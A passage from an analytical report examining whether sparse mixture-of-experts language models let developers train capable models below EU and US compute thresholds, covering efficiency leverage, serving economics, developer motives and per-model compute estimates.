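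The measured savings also depend on training settings. An earlier study led by Ludziejewski reported savings of more than tenfold, higher than most of the Ant Group results. Tian and colleagues point out that the earlier study started from a sparser design and used the same settings throughout, whereas their own team adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget. Using the same settings for both kinds of model can overstate the savings if those settings suit the dense models poorly.

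Another limitation of most studies, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), is that they vary the experts but leave the attention and dense layers unchanged. Redesigning the whole model might change the leverage. The Ant Group team did shift compute between attention and the experts, and found little effect when attention used 20% to 50% of the total.

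Memory and hardware limit how much of the theoretical saving a developer can use. *LatentMoE* (2026) separates accuracy per operation from accuracy per parameter, because stored parameters take up memory and spreading experts over many chips adds communication. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit into a given amount of memory. For a training budget of 10^24 FLOP, the best model that fit on one 80-gigabyte chip was dense, while the best that fit on eight had 16 experts. But limited memory does not always favor dense models. Among the models they trained with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal compute, those with two or four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one, because they used fewer operations per token and could train on more data.

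Sarkar and colleagues found a similar limit in training. They asked which design would reach the lowest loss on a small cluster running for five days. Very sparse models used less of the chips' capacity, and beyond about 96% inactive parameters the cluster could no longer perform the planned 3.3 × 10^21 operations in that time. The best design was therefore less sparse than the one that looked best when only operations were counted.

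This distinction matters legally because thresholds count operations, not the hours chips spend waiting. A developer who only wanted the lowest count for a given capability would choose a sparser model than one who wanted the best model from a fixed cluster. The leverage developers get in practice will often be somewhat below the maximum found in experiments.

### Whether equal loss means equal capability

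The legal question is about capabilities, and two models with the same loss can have different strengths. A sparse model's many stored parameters may help it remember facts, while reasoning may depend more on the computation applied to each token. If so, leverage based on loss would overstate how good sparse models are at reasoning.

The results for the large Ant Group pair only partly support this worry. The sparse model scored well below the dense model on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). But it did better on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.8 against 23.7), and on Multi-LogiEval, a test of multi-step logic (61.3 against 55.6). Among tests that depend more on knowledge, the sparse model led on MMLU, which has exam questions from many academic subjects (53.1 against 51.1), and trailed on CommonsenseQA (60.6 against 63.6). Its average over all the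 tests was 45.5, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

On this evidence, gains on reasoning are less consistent than the average suggests, but they are not systematically smaller than gains on recall. The evidence comes from only one pair of small models. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous skill would have to test for it directly, since a model could have a leverage of 7 on average loss and much less on that skill.

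Even on loss alone, the figure of 7 is slightly too high if the sparse model's final loss really was 0.01 higher than the dense model's. On the dense curve from the joint formula, lowering loss by 0.01 takes roughly an eighth more compute at this scale. Correcting for this difference would lower the measured leverage from 7.2 to a little over 6.

### What the savings mean at the thresholds

A sparse run matches a dense run at a threshold when its compute equals the threshold divided by the leverage. At a leverage of 7, a sparse run of about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP matches a dense run of 10^25 FLOP. The table also includes leverages of 2 and 4 to cover the lower estimates. Its last column applies each leverage to the hypothetical sparse model from the earlier sections, which took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

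| Leverage | Sparse run matching a dense run of 10^25 | Sparse run matching a dense run of 10^26 | Dense-equivalent compute of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

At a leverage of 7, any sparse run between 1.4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP stays under the EU threshold even though a dense model with the same loss would exceed it. At a leverage of 2, this range narrows to between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical model falls in the range if its leverage is above about 2.8. That value is near the low end of the measurements, so a similar model could plausibly fall inside or outside the range.

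The comparison also shows how much of the compute saving in the original example remains at equal capability. The dense model with 400 billion parameters took ten times as much compute as the sparse one. With a leverage of 7, the sparse model performs like a dense model trained with 70% of the larger amount. With a leverage of 2, the figure is only 20%, and most of the gap in compute reflects a gap in capability.

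Premise 3 therefore holds only for some models. Sparsity can bring a model under a threshold only if its dense counterpart would have exceeded the threshold by a factor smaller than the leverage. At a leverage of 7, a model that would need 10^26 FLOP as a dense design still needs 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but well below the American states' threshold. If leverage reaches 14.5 in runs of this size, as the Ant Group formula predicts for very sparse models, the model would need about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below the EU threshold too.

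All these estimates cover only pre-training, but the thresholds also count compute used in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. If sparsity saves less compute in those stages, the saving over the whole training process will be smaller than these estimates.

### Compared with a year of progress

Sparsity is one of many ways developers get more capability from the same compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the model's overall scaling efficiency, which reflects the combined effect of these methods, at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is one developer's figure for its own models, so the industry average could be higher or lower. At that rate, a leverage of 2 equals about nine months of progress, a leverage of 4 about a year and a half, and a leverage of 7 slightly more than two years.

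The comparison involves some double counting, because Kimi K3 is also sparser than its predecessor. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or one in 56, compared with one in 48 for Kimi K2. By the Ant Group formula, the added sparsity alone would improve efficiency by less than 10%, so the gain must have come mostly from other changes. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists new attention and layer designs and better training and data recipes. Improvements like these keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability in both sparse and dense models, whereas a developer gets the large saving from sparsity only once, when it stops building dense models.

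## Why developers choose sparse designs

Premise 4, that developers choose sparse designs to stay under a threshold, is less convincing because sparse models are also cheaper to train, and a company with many users may find them cheaper to run. Running costs soon overtake training costs. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of running its V3 and R1 models in late February 2025 at about $87,100 a day. At that rate, 64 days of service cost about as much as V3's $5.576 million final training run.

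### The cost of serving many users

Serving a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. The fair comparison is with a dense model of the same loss, not of the same total size. If both train on the same number of tokens, the dense model's parameter count equals V3's active parameters multiplied by the efficiency leverage. With a leverage of 4, near the middle of the measured range, the dense model has 148 billion parameters and needs about 296 billion operations per token.

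V3 needs a quarter of the dense model's arithmetic but 4.5 times its memory. Any token may use any expert, so all the experts have to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and the dense model 148. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so V3 doesn't fit on one server.

The chips also have to read parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters again for each token, so providers process many users' requests together in a batch. The whole batch shares one read in a dense model, but in a sparse model different requests use different experts, so the chips have to read more of the model for a larger batch. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), who work at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, conclude in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* that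 a sparse model needs "significantly more requests" to reach the same economy of scale.

Their description of V3 is detailed enough to estimate how many. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so it leaves any particular expert idle with a probability of 31/32. If the router chose at random, a batch of B requests would use this share of the experts:

share = 1 − (31/32)^B

The experts that the router chooses from hold about 654 billion parameters, and every token uses the other 17 billion. At one byte per parameter, the hardware therefore reads 17 gigabytes for each round of tokens in a batch, plus the share of the 654 gigabytes of expert parameters that the batch uses.

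Epoch AI estimates that on Nvidia's H100 chip, reading and arithmetic take equally long for a dense model at a batch size of around 300. Reading one gigabyte therefore takes about as long as 600 billion operations, and the slower of the two processes determines the time per token. With 1,000 requests, V3 reads 0.67 gigabytes per token, which takes as long as about 400 billion operations, far more than the 74 billion it performs. The dense model reads only 0.15 gigabytes per token, which takes less time than its 296 billion operations, so its time per token depends on arithmetic.

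| Requests in the batch | Gigabytes read per token, V3 | Gigabytes read per token, dense model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 148 | V3, by a factor of 4 |
| 10 | 19 | 15 | Dense, by 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 1.5 | Dense, by 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.15 | Dense, by 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 | V3, by a factor of 4 |

V3 is cheaper up to about 7 simultaneous requests and again above roughly 1,400, and it reaches its full fourfold advantage at about 5,400. These figures omit the time chips spend sending tokens to one another and the memory long conversations use, both of which disadvantage the sparse model.

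DeepSeek has enough users to reach the bottom row. The Decoder reports that its models produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 1.9 million per second. If each user received 20 tokens per second, DeepSeek was writing about 97,000 answers at once, enough for 18 batches of 5,400. The models also took in 608 billion tokens of input. DeepSeek served 56% of these from stored results, which left about 266 billion to process. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so arithmetic dominates this work and sparsity helps even with few users.

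### One user on one machine

The top row of the table suggests that a sparse model should also suit a single user. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls a batch of one the best case for such a model, provided there is enough memory to hold it. Most personal machines don't have enough. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-235B, a sparse model with 22 billion active parameters, on a machine with too little memory. Even compressed to 134 gigabytes, the model didn't fit, so the machine had to fetch experts from its disk. It read about 12 gigabytes for each token and produced 0.44 tokens per second. A dense model small enough to stay in memory would have run much faster.

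DeepSeek's own engineers are more optimistic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that personal computers with suitable chips run the older DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters active, at nearly 20 tokens per second. Dense models of similar capability typically run at fewer than ten on such hardware. The paper also reports that V3 reaches almost 20 on a server costing around $10,000. Both results are consistent with the table, because these machines had enough memory to hold the models. For a single user, the choice between sparse and dense models depends on memory, and someone who can't afford several hundred gigabytes of it is usually better off with a smaller dense model.

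### A dispute over the serving advantage

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), two researchers at the chip maker AMD, doubt that sparsity helps even large providers when serving users. In *The qs Inequality*, they modeled V3 on 64 chips and compared it with a dense model of equal quality. The dense model produced tokens 2.1 times as fast in conversations of about 1,000 tokens, 5.3 times as fast at 16,000 and 4.5 times as fast at 128,000. They conclude that developers should perhaps use sparsity to save on training, then serve users with a dense model trained on the sparse model's outputs.

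Their result for long conversations agrees with the table. A model stores vectors for every earlier token in a conversation. In V3 these take up about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, so fewer long conversations fit in memory at once. In the AMD calculation, the batch shrank from about 31,000 requests to 244, and the dense model has its largest advantage at that size.

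The AMD model's result for short conversations is harder to accept. With 31,000 requests, V3 should win easily, but it lost because moving tokens between chips took 17 times as long as the arithmetic. Zhao, Deng and colleagues say DeepSeek keeps its chips fully used by splitting each batch in two and computing one half while the other is in transit. The AMD model also allows for some overlap, but most of the delay remains. DeepSeek's description is based on a working service, while the AMD figures are calculated, but DeepSeek did not run an equally capable dense model for comparison.

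The AMD comparison also seems to make the dense model too small. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena assume that it needs five times V3's active parameters. They count 21 billion active parameters, or 8/256 of the total, which leaves out the parameters that every token uses, so their dense model has 105 billion. With the published figure of 37 billion, it would have 185 billion, about 1.8 times as many. That would remove most of the dense model's lead in short conversations, though probably not in long ones.

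Providers can also give up some of the advantage to serve users faster. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that providers must trade the cost of each token against the speed at which a user receives it, and that faster service usually means smaller batches. For fast service with short conversations, Epoch AI has a formula that estimates the size of the dense model that would cost as much to run as a given sparse model. For V3, it gives about 217 billion parameters. By that estimate, V3 is more expensive to serve quickly than the 148-billion-parameter dense model, but much cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta.

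If the AMD researchers are right, low serving costs can't explain why companies serve sparse models to millions of people. The savings in training are enough to explain that choice.

### The reasons developers give

DeepSeek's main reason for using a sparse design is lower training cost, which Zhao, Deng and colleagues call the design's "primary advantage". They estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek and Meta also used different data and methods, so the nearly tenfold gap between V3 and Llama does not measure efficiency leverage.

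Sparsity also saves time. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of V3's final run works out to about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. With a leverage of 4, training an equally good dense model on the same chips would have taken more than seven months. Sparsity shortens the smaller trial runs before the final one too, so researchers with a fixed number of chips can test more ideas.

Meta built only dense Llama models until April 2025. Its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that the company switched to sparse models because they deliver higher quality for a fixed training budget, cost less to serve, and respond faster. Meta also designed for particular hardware. For example, Llama 4 Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, can run on a single server of H100 chips.

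Ant Group, the company behind the most direct measurements of efficiency leverage, was short of high-end chips. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on its Ling models, describes persistent shortages and explains how the company spread training over five types of hardware. Processing 1 trillion tokens cost about 5.08 million yuan on lower-grade chips, compared with 6.35 million on high-end ones. This 20% saving came from the cheaper chips and was separate from any saving due to sparsity. US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so government policy may well have encouraged sparse designs in China by making computation scarce, rather than through compute thresholds.

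Technical reports are weak evidence about motives, since a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to say so in one. But the reasons developers give are specific, and outsiders can check them against costs. They also match what others in the field say. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls mixture-of-experts the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from its running cost, but warns that such models are harder to serve.

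### Sparse designs came before the thresholds

| Year | Sparse models | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shazeer and colleagues publish a sparse mixture-of-experts layer for language models | None |
| 2020–2022 | Google researchers publish GShard, Switch Transformer and GLaM | The EU's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, has none |
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, reportedly sparse; Mistral releases Mixtral | President Biden's executive order sets 10^26 |
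| 2024 | xAI publishes Grok-1; DeepSeek releases V2 and V3 | The EU adopts the AI Act with 10^25 |
| 2025 | Meta releases its first sparse Llama models | The EU threshold takes effect; California adopts 10^26 |

Several early sparse models showed the savings that developers cite today, at a time when there was no compute threshold to avoid. GLaM matched the quality of dense models at a fraction of their training cost, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Switch Transformer had up to 2,048 experts and used only one for each token.

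GPT-4 is a less certain case because OpenAI has not confirmed its design. SemiAnalysis describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, and Epoch AI uses outside reports that it has 16 experts, two of them active, and 1.8 trillion total parameters. If the reports are right, one of the best-known models was already sparse when governments chose their thresholds. In any case, Mixtral and Grok-1 were publicly known to use mixture-of-experts designs before the EU adopted its law in June 2024.

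This history rules out thresholds as the origin of sparse models. It doesn't show why a particular company chose its design in 2025 or 2026, when every developer already knew what the thresholds were.

### What evasion would look like

The most direct evidence of deliberate evasion would be internal documents in which a company compares designs by their legal consequences. Such documents might surface through a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator's request, but none has come to light. No case has been reported of a developer choosing sparsity to stay under a threshold, and those who predict this behavior, such as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, don't name one. The lack of known cases is not strong evidence that developers haven't done this, because the EU duties have applied only since August 2025 and companies rarely publish legal advice.

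Models might also bunch just below a threshold, with unusually few just above it. Economists look for this pattern in millions of tax returns, but only a few dozen models have come near 10^25 FLOP, and many developers don't disclose their compute. Individual cases are weak evidence. Epoch AI names Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B as models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, but Llama 3 70B is dense, so sparsity doesn't explain why it used less than that, and Meta went on to train the much larger 405B model.

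The most suspicious single figure belongs to DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model has 49 billion active parameters, as reported in The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). The usual formula gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% below the EU threshold, but the formula isn't accurate to 3%. It gives 222 billion operations per token for V3, while DeepSeek's own figure, which includes the attention step the formula omits, is about 250 billion. The same correction would put V4-Pro at about 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. V4-Pro has a different attention design, so its correction may be smaller, but the later training stages also count toward the total. A company that wanted to be safely under the threshold would have left more room. V4-Pro also took roughly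 three times as much pre-training compute as V3, which moved DeepSeek closer to the threshold.

Another test is whether designs change when a law takes effect. Meta switched to sparse models four months before the EU duties began. Critics could cite that timing, but Meta also used the new design for its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Meta announced it. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters. If it trained on the full 30 trillion tokens that Meta describes, it would reach about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. The whole industry has been moving toward sparse models for commercial reasons, so a more informative test would compare developers that sell in the EU with those that don't.

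A better sign of evasion would be a model sparser than its developer's costs can justify. *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding experts makes a model significantly more expensive to serve, even when it adds nothing to the training budget. A company that pays for its own serving therefore has a reason to stop adding experts at some point, but one that cared mostly about its compute total would continue. Outsiders could in principle look for such models, although a company that publishes its models for others to run has less reason to worry about serving costs.

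### Compliance costs and close decisions

The money sparsity saves suggests how strong a legal motive would have to be to rival the commercial one. If V3's dense equivalent cost four times as much to serve, DeepSeek would spend about $261,000 more a day, or $95 million more a year. If it cost only twice as much, DeepSeek would spend $32 million more a year. Training the dense model would add a one-time cost of about $17 million at a leverage of 4. For comparison, a compliance team of 50 people at a generous $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year.

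So serving costs probably outweigh compliance costs for a provider with DeepSeek's traffic, unless the AMD researchers are right that the serving advantage doesn't exist. If they are, the choice depends on compliance costs and training savings, which are similar in size. The same is true for a company with few users, because it saves little on serving with either design.

Compliance costs also differ between companies. A company that already has a model above the compute threshold has written its risk framework and hired evaluators, so another such model adds less work. A company about to cross the threshold for the first time faces the whole expense, along with burdens that are hard to quantify, such as a delayed release or a duty to report incidents. If thresholds influence design at all, they are most likely to do so at companies that have not yet crossed one.

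A developer with good commercial reasons for choosing sparsity may also have a legal one. A threshold could still decide a close case, and a company that wanted to avoid the rules could honestly defend the choice on cost alone. But the commercial case for sparse designs is usually strong enough that few decisions between sparse and dense will be close. Adjusting the size of the training run is an easier way to stay under a threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by a tenth to get under the EU threshold, which would raise the loss by about 0.01 or less, based on the loss curves in the previous section. The developer would evade the rules with almost no loss of capability, and could do so just as well with a dense model.

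## Which sparse models fall above and below the thresholds

Defenders can answer premise 3 by arguing that the best models are trained with far more compute than a threshold, so a severalfold saving won't bring them under it. Whether this answer works depends on how large those training runs are and on what developers do with the compute that sparsity saves.

### Cheaper models or better ones

Suppose a company can afford a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a sparse design gives it an efficiency leverage of 4. If the company only wants to match a dense model trained with its whole budget, it needs 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and stays under the EU threshold. If it wants the best model it can train with that budget, it still uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as it would without sparsity, and gets the equivalent of a dense run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

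Leading developers have increased their compute budgets as sparse designs have spread. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Competition explains much of this growth. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably can't close the gap through better methods, because the rivals can usually adopt those methods too. A leading company that used sparsity only to cut training costs would fall behind one that used it to build a stronger model.

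Smaller developers often reason the same way. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, but kept only eight active, to get a lower loss from the same compute. With the more efficient methods of its next flagship, Kimi K3, Moonshot could have matched K2 using roughly 40% of the compute, but it raised the active parameters from 32 billion to 104 billion, which more than tripled the arithmetic per training token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes the company's argument that open models had stayed near 1 trillion parameters for too long and needed larger pre-training runs.

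*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, one trained with less compute than DeepSeek's earlier V3 and one with more. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, about a third as many as V3.2, which was developed from V3. Even so, its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. By the usual formula, V4-Flash's pre-training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than Epoch AI's estimate for V3. The larger model, V4-Pro, took roughly three times as much as V3. Extra sparsity can explain little of V4-Flash's efficiency, since the model uses 4.6% of its parameters for each token, only slightly less than V3.2's 5.5%.

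The fixed-budget reply also fails when a company's compute budget is below the threshold. If a company spends its entire budget of 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a sparse model with a leverage of 4, it gets the equivalent of a dense run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its training compute stays below the EU threshold.

### How many models cross each line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule out that they reached it. To find candidates, its researchers looked through recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

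Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. It usually gave the high-precision rating because the developer had published parameter and token counts. Where developers had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

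In one of those test cases, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model whose true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An overestimate is expected for a sparse model because benchmark scores reflect something closer to dense-equivalent compute. This is only one case, though, and the method also overestimated a dense model, Qwen-2.5 72B, by a factor of nearly two. Still, several models are on the list because of their benchmark scores alone, and a sparse model among them could actually be below the threshold.

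Counts of models above 10^26 are less certain. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed there. Epoch AI's table of capability scores, which runs to December 2025, also places GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above the line, at 3.8 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. But the mid-2025 list had GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so revising one estimate moved the model across the American threshold. The table has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, three of the strongest models in it.

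The available projections are older than these models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 projection was 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Steady growth between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030 would give about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

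The agreement between the two forecasts offers limited reassurance, because both start from spending and extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI projected investment in the largest training run, then sampled the other models from the historical distribution of sizes below it. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute for AI, set aside 30% to 40% of it for training released models, and divided that share among model sizes in the same proportions as in past years. Neither method allows for a developer using an efficiency gain to train with less compute. Because the forecasts assume the fixed-budget reply, they can't serve as evidence for it.

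There is at least one sign that they may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of its current estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months earlier.

### Sparse models with published figures

The table below applies a leverage of 2 to 7, the range from the earlier section on savings, to ten sparse models. Compute figures marked E are Epoch AI's estimates, and the others come from the formula 6 × N × D. Token counts marked ≈ are calculated from Epoch AI's compute figures. A dash means the row's sources, mainly Epoch AI's table, don't give the number.

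| Model and release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Total-parameter count (FLOP) | Dense-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | ≈15 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 (E) | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 | Below both |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Apr 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | ≈22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 (E) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | Below both |
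| Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 | Below both |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, Jul 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | ≈36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 (E) | 5.1 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^25 | Below both |
| gpt-oss-120b, Aug 2025 | — | — | — | 4.9 × 10^24 (E) | — | 9.8 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^25 | Below both |
| Qwen3-Max, Sep 2025 | about 1 trillion | — | — | 1.5 × 10^25 (E, speculative) | — | 3.0 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Perhaps above 10^25, below 10^26 |
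| GLM-4.6, Sep 2025 | — | — | — | 4.4 × 10^24 (E) | — | 8.8 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 | Below both |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, Apr 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | Below both |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^25 | Too close to call at 10^25, below 10^26 |
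| Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 to 5.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | Probably above 10^25, below 10^26 |

The Qwen and GLM rows are a generation old because their developers, Alibaba and Zhipu, released newer flagships in 2026, including Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI has a figure for the French company Mistral's sparse Mixtral 8x22B from April 2024 (2.3 × 10^24 FLOP) but none for the later Mistral Medium 3.

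Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is speculative, so the model could be on either side of the EU threshold. The labels overstate the uncertainty for models with published sizes and token counts, because the formula for pre-training compute is rarely off by more than a few tens of percent. Later training stages are harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 for K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 with further training in reasoning, compared with 3.0 × 10^24 for K2's pre-training.

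If the attention step hasn't already put V4-Pro past 10^25, the later training stages could well do so. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company trained a separate specialist in each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one model to imitate all of them. If the specialists' training counts, it would need to add only 3% to V4-Pro's compute to put it over the threshold. The technical documentation that DeepSeek (2026) published with the model gives its parameter counts but no compute figure.

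Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 gives no token count, so the K3 row assumes a range from 15.5 trillion tokens, the figure for Kimi K2, to 33 trillion, the figure for V4-Pro. K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens, and Moonshot probably trained it on more data than the much smaller K2. To pass 10^26 FLOP, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens.

Sparsity kept each of the seven models below both thresholds under the EU one if the model's leverage was high enough: at least about 2 for Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, 2.3 for GLM-4.6, 2.9 for DeepSeek-V3, 3.4 for Kimi K2, 4 for V4-Flash and 4.5 for Maverick. These values are all within the measured range, with the lowest at its bottom edge. At least some of these models therefore probably escaped a threshold that equally capable dense models would have crossed.

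### Meta's move from dense to sparse

Meta's two models closely resemble the hypothetical pair in the first section because they have almost the same total size. Epoch AI's table lists both models' scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and adjusts for their difficulty.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | April 2025 |
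| Design | Dense | Sparse |
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 17 billion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Capabilities Index | 127.8 | 132.7 |
| Confidence interval | 119.3 to 130.3 | 126.7 to 134.9 |

Maverick took about 17 times less compute to train. It uses 24 times fewer parameters for each token, but Meta trained it on about 1.4 times as many tokens, which offset part of the reduction. The intervals overlap, so Maverick may not be the better model, but the scores are no evidence that it is much worse.

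A leverage of 7 would account for less than half of the factor of 17. The two releases were about eight months apart, which adds a factor of about 1.9 at Moonshot's rate of progress of 2.5 times a year. Together the two factors make about 13, or less than 8 if the leverage is 4. Some of the remainder may come from Meta's use of a larger model as a teacher, and some from noise in the scores. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of sparsity, and citing the whole factor of 17 as the size of the loophole would overstate it.

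Training Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times as much compute as the EU threshold, while training Maverick used about a fifth of the threshold, so only Llama 3.1 405B crosses the line for the extra duties. This should trouble anyone who thinks a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B needs those duties.

But the EU rule is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, and those had improved by the time Maverick came out. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored within about two points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) and about one point of GPT-4o (128.5), both released in the preceding months. When Maverick was released, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 144.0, more than 11 points above it. The threshold covered Llama 3.1 405B, which was near the frontier, but not Maverick, which wasn't, and this is roughly what legislators wanted. Behemoth, the larger sparse model that Meta was still training,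 was on course to exceed the threshold.

### The leading models

The fixed-budget reply holds up well for flagship models at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twice that for GPT-5, and fifty times the threshold for Grok 4. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but it would have to be more than six times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's design, but if the model is sparse, sparsity did not keep it out of the EU's rules.

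The reply is weaker for the smaller models that the same companies sell, because a capable model may be under the threshold even when the company's flagship is over it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, given their size. On the Capabilities Index, o4-mini scored 144.9, less than two points behind the full-size o3, which came out on the same day. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of o4-mini's performance is due to sparsity, since a small model can also learn from a larger one's outputs.

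Sparsity may keep even a flagship model below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 scored 150.0, higher than Grok 4's 147.4. Its training compute is estimated at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's. If GPT-5 is sparse with a leverage of only 1.6, meaning that an equally capable dense model would need 1.6 times as much compute, that dense model would have crossed the threshold. This would be the clearest case of sparsity mattering under the American laws, but the compute figure is speculative and GPT-5's design is unknown.

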